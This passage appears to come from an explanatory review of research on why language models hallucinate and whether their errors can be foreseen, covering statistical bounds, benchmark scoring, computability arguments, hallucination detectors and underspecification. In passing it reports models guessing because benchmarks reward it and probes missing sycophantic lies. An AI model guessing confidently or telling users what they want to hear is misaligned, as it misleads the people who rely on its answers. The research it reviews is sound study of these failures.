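Kalai and Vempala themselves limit the first premise. They contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get this comparison right without having seen it, so there is no statistical reason for errors on such facts.

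Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination, are not statistically inevitable. People usually mention a published article in several places, if only on the author's own web page, so few articles should be singletons. Models invented references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one of the causes. The singleton bound may therefore not account for a large part of what users complain about.

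The general inequality still covers such errors, because a model can be a poor classifier for reasons other than a lack of pattern. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, choose each word using only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model has only "out of" to work from, which gives it no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that looks back far enough to include the pronoun does not have this problem.

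In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it consistently answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The task is probably difficult because these models receive the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, was better suited to the task. It spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

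Kalai and colleagues list further sources of error, including questions that no practical computer can solve, prompts unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in the training text itself. Only the questions in the first group are impossible for every model to solve, and "I don't know" is still a valid answer to them.

### Calibration and the option to abstain

The second premise has a good theoretical justification for base models. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose a model gives the accepted statements 70% of its probability, although they make up only 60% of the text. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and all others up, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling. Gradient descent should therefore bring δ close to zero if the network is flexible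 enough to make this adjustment.

The evidence from real models is less direct. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns statements a model writes freely.

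Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors. In the example with one unknown birthday, a model might put all its probability on a single wrong date. The model is then always wrong, even though δ is 1 and the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at least zero.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it also has a δ of 1 if the training text always names a date. It counts as miscalibrated because δ compares the model with its training text, and people who write about birthdays seldom say that they don't know the date. Calibration in the usual sense concerns only the claims a model makes, so a model that always abstains cannot be miscalibrated. The second and third premises are closely linked because a model that imitates its training text may abstain only as often as the text does.

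For this reason, Kalai and Vempala write that their bound "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and Kalai and colleagues, who also proved a bound, say hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be little use as a chatbot, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must state falsehoods.

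However, a model that abstains answers fewer questions. If one birthday question in five concerns someone missing from the training data, the model has to decline one question in five to avoid the errors. To do this without also declining questions it could answer correctly, it has to distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it has not.

Hallucination persists even though developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

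Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should include a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is then q − 9(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 90%. The question has to include the target because the best way of answering depends on the penalty. They base this proposal on an argument about incentives, and did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less.

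### Testing the singleton bound

Measuring the bound in a commercial chatbot would require the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore made their own training data for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took entries from a film database, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the entries were repeated. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the item before it, on 10,000 entries at a time. Such a model can join the first half of one film's entry to the second half of another's, producing a plausible falsehood.

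As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. But it means that nobody can calculate a model's hallucination rate just by counting singletons. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation, but found that the multipliers varied too much with the model's type, size and data for this to work.

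They then used the miscalibration term to reduce errors. While training language models on short biographies, they repeated as little as 5% of the examples, so that the models became overconfident about those. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. Developers normally remove duplicates from training data, and this result gives them a reason to keep some.

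These experiments support the theory's predictions that more rare facts lead to more false statements and that deliberate miscalibration can lead to fewer. But they used small, artificial collections of facts, so we can't tell from them how much of a chatbot's hallucination comes from singletons.

### Going beyond the training data

The bound may disappear for miscalibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework such models can avoid hallucination only by never saying anything new.

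They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. The first is that there are at most K true statements, a tiny number compared with the number of unseen statements, |U|. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same probability q of being true. The expected number of true unseen statements is then q|U|. This cannot exceed K, so any new statement the model makes has at most a K/|U| chance of being true.

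From this Das and Srivastava derive a bound without any calibration term. For any ε between K/|U| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and ε = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 0.98. We could then be 95% sure that at least 98% of the statements the model produces beyond its training data are false. More data would not change this as long as the model kept producing such statements and true statements stayed equally rare among the unseen ones.

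The argument depends entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add will produce correct new sums. The framework also relies on an unusual definition of a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that does not occur in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

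Das and Srivastava tested a case that breaks the assumption. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But models this simple rarely write a good new sentence, so a close match was likely. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether modern language models would show the same pattern.

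Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption with a more realistic one. They suppose that besides the many implausible statements there is a "frontier" of plausible ones, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the frontier statements that a model makes, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each statement has between a 25% and a 50% chance of being true, the model is expected to make between one and three false statements for every discovery.

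They tested this on two open-weight models, which they trained to propose materials with given properties and DNA edits with given effects. The training sets for each task had singleton rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. For materials, a proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a material added to a public database after the date of the training data. Higher singleton rates led to more discoveries in both fields and both models. In another test, on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations increased together.

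Two details weaken the comparison with the theory. For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted sets of chemical elements, such as iron and oxygen, rather than single facts. They also gave no credit for a material that meets the requirements but differs from the recorded one, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been good proposals. However, discoveries still rose with the singleton rate when they kept the variety of elements constant, which rules out variety as the explanation. When they trained one of the models three or five times on the same examples, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared. This agrees with Miao and Kearns's finding that repetition changes how a model uses what it has learned.

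A model that never went beyond its training data would avoid these errors but make no discoveries. This is a practical reason to accept some false statements, even where the model could avoid them by abstaining.

### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a different proof of inevitability, which uses no statistics, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They represent the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gives a wrong output for at least one input, however long it is trained.

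The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If we number all the models along one side of a table and all the questions along the other, we can choose the correct answer to each question so that it contradicts the answer from the model with the same number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
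| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model is now wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of every model at every stage of its training, if a computer program could produce the list. Xu and colleagues argue that such a list covers all current language models. If there are more than two possible answers, one can also choose each correct answer so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

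Later papers have drawn strong conclusions from this argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, uses it to describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional".

That does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users run into one only about once in a million questions.

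*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the training examples are correct and come from the same distribution as the later questions. Under these assumptions, there is a training method that, given enough examples, brings the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The method in the proof is memorisation. It works because almost all questions are shorter than some length and only finitely many texts are that short, so a large enough training set will contain nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask.

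This method needs far too much data to be practical. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion different texts of just ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the method. Their result shows, as they intended, that the diagonal argument cannot be what causes hallucination in practice. If a chatbot often gives false answers, the cause must lie in its data or its training method.

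Their reply does not refute the singleton bound. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training data and the real world come from the same source, but they set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible, because a training set that contains nearly every question has almost no missing mass and almost no singletons, so the minimum error rate also shrinks towards zero. Kalai and Vempala doubt that real data ever reach that point, since in many large collections the share of entries that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

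Xu and colleagues also mean something different by "inevitable". In their framework each question has one correct output, so a model that replies "I don't know" to a question with a definite answer is hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, so by their definition a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining whenever it is unsure, even if it hallucinates often by Xu and colleagues' definition.

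### How predictable the unavoidable errors are

The statistical theorems set a minimum error rate for a model that imitates its training text and answers questions about facts that follow no pattern. They do not identify which answers will be wrong, and they give no reason to think that identifying them is impossible.

The learner that memorises every birthday in its training data has to guess the rest. If 20% of the questions concern people it has never seen, a predictor who knows only this rate will forecast a 20% chance of error every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. A predictor who also has the training list can forecast a correct answer for everyone on it and an error with a probability of 364/365 for everyone else. Her average score is about 0.0005, and she needs hardly any computing. The errors are predictable even though the birthdays follow no pattern, because every error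 concerns someone missing from the list.

Real models are harder to forecast. They do not retain some of the facts in their training data, the same fact can appear in many wordings, and developers seldom publish the data. A user who has only the prompt may forecast no better than the first predictor, but someone with the data could still make the second predictor's forecasts.

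## Whether false answers can be foreseen one by one

Researchers who don't have a chatbot's training data can still look for signs in the model that an answer may be false. They can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, train classifiers on the values inside the network, or work out how the network produces an answer and check whether that process ran normally.

### Scoring a detector

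Most of these studies report a score called AUC-ROC, or AUC for short. A detector gives each answer a number, higher for more suspicious answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen correct one.

Suppose a detector gives two false answers the numbers 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a correct one. The false answer has the higher number in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

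The AUC depends only on the order of the detector's numbers. Dividing them all by ten would leave it at 0.83, so a high AUC does not show that the numbers are calibrated.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that has to guess will often guess differently each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so anyone who asked more than once had good reason to distrust the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They had a model answer each question ten times and sorted the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" went into the same group. To decide whether two answers belonged together, they had another language model judge whether each implied the other. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group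 c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each group can stand in for P(c). Ten answers with the same meaning then have a semantic entropy of 0. A six-to-four split between two meanings gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691, because it also counts differences in phrasing. A third method, which showed the model its own answers and asked whether the main one was true, scored 0.698.

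A detector with an AUC of 0.79 can leave most of the uncertainty about which answers are false. Consider a simple one that reaches this AUC by flagging 79% of false answers and 21% of correct ones. If half of all answers are false, using it can lower a predictor's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17. If only 4% are false, the score falls only from 0.038 to 0.036, and about 14% of the flagged answers are false.

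Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that it depends only on the model's output probabilities. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time therefore gets the same score as one that repeats a true statement every time. In bias-variance terms, semantic entropy responds to variance but not to bias, so drawing more answers doesn't help detect these errors. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

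The method can also raise false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The sorting step put these into different groups, so a correct answer looked like a guess.

Generating ten more answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computing, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from values inside the network, without repeated sampling.

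### Classifiers trained on internal values

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. The usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

where θ·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers collect many answers, label each one as correct or false, and adjust θ and b until the probe fits the labels. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe could in principle catch consistent errors, because it learns from examples of them. It also needs only one run of the model.

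The main difficulty is working out what a probe has learned. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined several detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people have marked the hallucinations. The models had to answer questions from a passage, summarise a text, or turn structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when it wrote prose from data, 52% when it answered questions, and 46% when it summarised.

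Dubanowska and colleagues compared the detectors with a rule that flags every response in the data-to-prose task and no others. The rule had an AUC of 0.71, while the detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75. One of them, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 on the whole collection but only 0.40 within the data-to-prose task, which is worse than guessing.

The type of task, like the fog in the self-driving example, explains the error rate but not which summary contains a false statement. The detectors' scores on the whole collection therefore showed mainly that they could tell tasks with high error rates from those with lower ones. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

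Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern with seven sets of questions. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge sets, but mostly failed on biology and mathematics. Training a probe on six sets did not make it reliable on the seventh. But a probe trained on all seven did almost as well as separate probes trained for each set.

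The hidden states contained information about errors in every subject, but finding it required labelled answers from that subject. This fits Young's point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how data can be obtained. Without labelled answers to a new kind of question, a predictor may be unable to use a signal already in the network.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes' weights for different tasks pointing in nearly perpendicular directions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, on a measure where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. But 0.5 is a loose threshold for "nearly perpendicular", because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of these hidden states, typically have a cosine similarity about 0.02 above or below 0. The probes may therefore share something, even if it is too little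 to make them useful on one another's tasks.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a second language model reads a finished text, and a probe on that model's hidden states looks for statements that the source document does not support. The probe still worked when moved from one collection of news articles to another. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a similar set-up with four different reading models. Probes trained only on RAGTruth scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on question answering in another collection, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The lower dialogue scores could be explained by the lack of dialogue in RAGTruth, but RAGTruth does contain summaries, so a probe can fail on new material even when its training data included a task of the same name.

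Probes seem to transfer better between models than between tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that a probe trained on one model's answers typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when applied to another's. Such a probe must be detecting something that false claims from different models have in common.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a more worrying failure in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another special kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, which means it mostly ranked statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the types together scored high on each. As with Azizian and colleagues' probes, the signal was present, but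 finding it required examples of each kind of falsehood in advance.

### Why a familiar name can lead to a false answer

A mechanistic explanation might let a predictor foresee errors she has no examples of. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes part of the mechanism behind one common type of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

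They built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million *features*, values that often become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the name of a sport. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the replacement only approximates the original, they tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and Claude replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it only the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Its later training as an assistant evidently produced something that stops it from guessing.

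A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks Claude a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Claude name sports apparently at random, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

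This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, whose name did not activate these features.

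The account makes a different prediction from the birthday example, where every error concerned someone missing from the training data. A model with this mechanism should usually decline questions about complete strangers and be more likely to invent facts about people who are fairly well known. A user could apply this rule without access to the weights, but would have to guess which names are familiar to the model.

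But Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how well the rule forecasts errors over a large set of questions. Some interventions also gave unexpected results. For example, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline. They generally had to change features by much more than the features vary naturally to get interesting effects, and they take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose examples where their method worked, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

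### Forecasting from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested directly whether knowing a mechanism improves forecasts. They mainly used the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it five tasks:

- **IOI**: find the name that appears only once in a sentence, such as "Anna" in "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a pen to".
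- **PriceTag**: say whether a price lies between two limits.
- **RAVEL**: name the country that a city is in.
- **MMLU**: answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- **UnlearnHP**: pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. An answer that gives the book away counts as wrong.

Earlier research had worked out how models solve the first two tasks. For the other three, the mechanism was only partly known.

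In IOI, the model first determines whether the name that appears once is the first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. To find where the model stores this position, Huang and colleagues searched for a part of the hidden state that, when copied from one prompt into another, changes the answer as this description predicts.

Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the same operation to check a new answer. They take a prompt that the model gets right, such as "Carla and David were at the station. Carla decided to give a map to", where the answer is "David". They then copy the stored value from the sentence about Anna and Ben into this prompt. If that value clearly means "first", the model should now answer "Carla". They repeat this with several prompts, and the more often the result agrees with the description, the more likely they think it is that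 the original answer is correct.

The second method, *value probing*, trains a classifier to read the stored value itself. In IOI, the classifier would estimate the probability of each possible value, "first" and "second". The higher probability serves as the forecast, so an unclear value counts as a warning of an error. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

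Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with ordinary probes trained to predict correctness. Some probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and others used parts that play no role in the known mechanism. Every test set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

They fitted all the methods on one style of prompt, then changed details that should not affect the solution. For each task, the table gives the AUC on the original prompts, then the AUC after one such change. Counterfactual simulation and the model's own probability each had several versions, and the table gives a high-scoring one of each.

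| Task and change | Model's own probability | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, example cities from a single country | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
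| MMLU, extra misleading option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Knowing the mechanism helped little on the original prompts, where the ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. On the changed prompts, the probe often did little better than chance, while simulation was the best method in eight of Huang and colleagues' ten tests. A probe can rely on anything that happens to accompany errors in its training examples, such as a feature of the wording. Simulation checks only values that the model uses to produce its answer, so it has fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

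When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the part of the hidden state that stores the relevant value, its performance usually dropped less than that of the other probes. For example, its AUC with Chinese names was 0.806, compared with 0.607 for the probe at the last token. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the value is stored, even without running the simulation.

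These results are good evidence that some apparently unpredictable errors are only unexplained. When the currency sign is changed, a predictor who knows how the model compares prices forecasts much better than one who doesn't, even though both have the same weights and the same prompt.

These results support less than the paper's title suggests. Huang and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for prompts that differ in ways irrelevant to the solution, not for prompts from a subject new to the model or the detector. The method also requires someone to know the mechanism first. For MMLU, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it solves problems in law or algebra, and simulation had only a small advantage.

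Simulation also takes a lot of computing, because it needs several further runs after the model has answered. It is therefore closer to checking an answer than to foreseeing it. Value probing needs much less computing but was less accurate. Half the answers in every test set were wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a user would get. On the original PriceTag prompts, the model was right 96% of the time. When errors are that rare, a detector with an AUC of 0.79 is wrong about most of the answers it flags.

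Harder problems leave much more unexplained. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition in which researchers predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem is altered, for instance by changing its numbers. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on hidden states was right up to 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty in the model's written reasoning reached 69%, give or take 10 points. These are baselines for competitors to beat, so they don't show how much more accurate a better method could be. But nobody has yet described how a model solves such problems in the detail that Huang and colleagues had for comparing two prices.

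## How models with equal test scores come to behave differently

Huang and colleagues forecast the errors of models that were already trained. Training the same network again with a new random seed produces a different model, usually with almost the same test score, but the two may behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data. This is the basis of another argument that unpredictability is inevitable, which would apply even if the training data contained no rare facts.

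### Many functions, one test score

The argument comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well.
2. The seed and the details of the training method determine which of these functions a training run produces.
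3. The held-out test uses the same kind of data as training, so all these functions get about the same score.
4. The test score therefore does not settle how the model will behave on new kinds of input.

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many such models.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts can determine only this difference. If it is 0.3 per day, the counts fit both a disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. About 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 40% in the second. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to tell the two diseases apart, but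 a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could do so.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs that mostly show cars in cities and birds in nature. A network can label them correctly by looking at the object or at the background, and only a photograph of something like a bird in a city street would show which it uses. Teney and colleagues conclude that scores on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without added assumptions about the task.

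They also trained models to answer questions about photographs, adding a penalty that pushed each model to rely on different features. Three of the models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions while using different parts of the images. This shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them, because the penalty forced these models apart.

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the share of a network's possible functions that fit the training and validation data but almost always disagree with one another on unfamiliar inputs. They define it for yes-or-no questions, but the definition can't hold literally for more than two models, because if two models always disagree, a third must agree with one of them on every question. In practice, it is easier to train the same network several times and compare the results.

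### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues did this for several kinds of network. They first checked that the runs scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then compared them on "stress tests" with less familiar inputs. They were looking for a spread between runs, rather than just a lower average. If the training data contain a misleading clue, every run may learn it and fail in the same way, whatever its seed. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous.

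They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a different seed each time. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
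| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. Knowing which runs did best on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting which would do best on altered ones. The larger network varied less on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast, so more data and a bigger network did not remove the problem.

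However, ResNet-50's average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, far more than the 2.4-point spread between runs. All the runs did badly, and testing one would have been enough to predict that the others would too. Underspecification, as these experiments measure it, explains the differences between runs but not most of the drop. The experiments may also understate underspecification, since runs that differ only in their seed are a narrow sample of the functions that fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator for this reason.

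Their main medical case is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different random starting weights, then tested all ten models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Scores on small test sets vary more by chance, and the new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. But the difference was still significant after allowing for this (z = 2.47, p = 0.007); chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

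A hospital with only the standard test results could not have known which of the ten models to choose for the new camera. With enough labelled images from that camera, it could have compared them directly. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing for every behaviour an application needs. Their findings suggest that models can have these behaviours without losing accuracy on familiar data.

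### Why test scores vary between equally good models

Even on ordinary test images, runs with different seeds get slightly different scores, which might mean that some seeds are better than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) investigated this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

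Jordan proved that some of this variation follows from calibration. His theorem concerns the calibration of a whole group of runs, not of one model's stated probabilities. If 70% of the runs label certain pictures "cat", then 70% of those pictures must really be cats. For a task with two categories and a test set of n pictures, the theorem states that

average variance of the test error between runs = err/(2n) + (1 − 1/n)·V

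where err is the average error rate of the runs and V is the variance between runs of the error rate on the whole distribution, meaning all the pictures the test set might have contained. The average on the left is over possible test sets.

To derive the first term, suppose a share q of the runs label a picture "cat" and the rest label it "dog". By calibration, the picture is a cat with probability q. A run can call a dog a cat or a cat a dog, each with probability q(1 − q), so the chance of an error is 2q(1 − q). But the picture has one true label, so the share of runs that get it wrong is either q or 1 − q. In both cases the variance between runs is q(1 − q), half the chance of an error. Averaging over n pictures with independent errors divides the variance by n, which gives err/(2n). The term with V allows for runs that are better or worse overall.

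For example, suppose every run is right about 800 of 1,000 test pictures, while on each of the other 200 half the runs say "cat" and half say "dog". If 100 of these 200 are cats, the runs are calibrated. Each run gets about 100 pictures wrong, an error rate of 10%. The exact number varies like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about 7. The runs' test scores will therefore have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, even if all the runs would be equally accurate over many more pictures. The formula gives the same result, since with V = 0 it gives 0.10/2,000 = 0.00005, whose square root is about 0.007.

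The theorem assumes calibration, which earlier researchers had found to hold approximately for neural networks, and derives how much their scores must vary. It does not make this variation inevitable, because a training procedure need not be calibrated. A procedure that produces the same model every time has no variation, but if that model ever makes a mistake, the procedure is not calibrated in Jordan's sense, because 100% of its runs give the same wrong label. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear model on the same pictures, its scores had a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

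Jordan tested the formula by dividing the ten categories into two groups in all 511 possible ways and training networks to tell the groups apart. From only the error rate and test set size, the formula predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For k > 2 categories, he proved only that the variance is at least err/(nk). With all ten categories, this guarantees a standard deviation of at least about 0.07 points, roughly half of what he measured.

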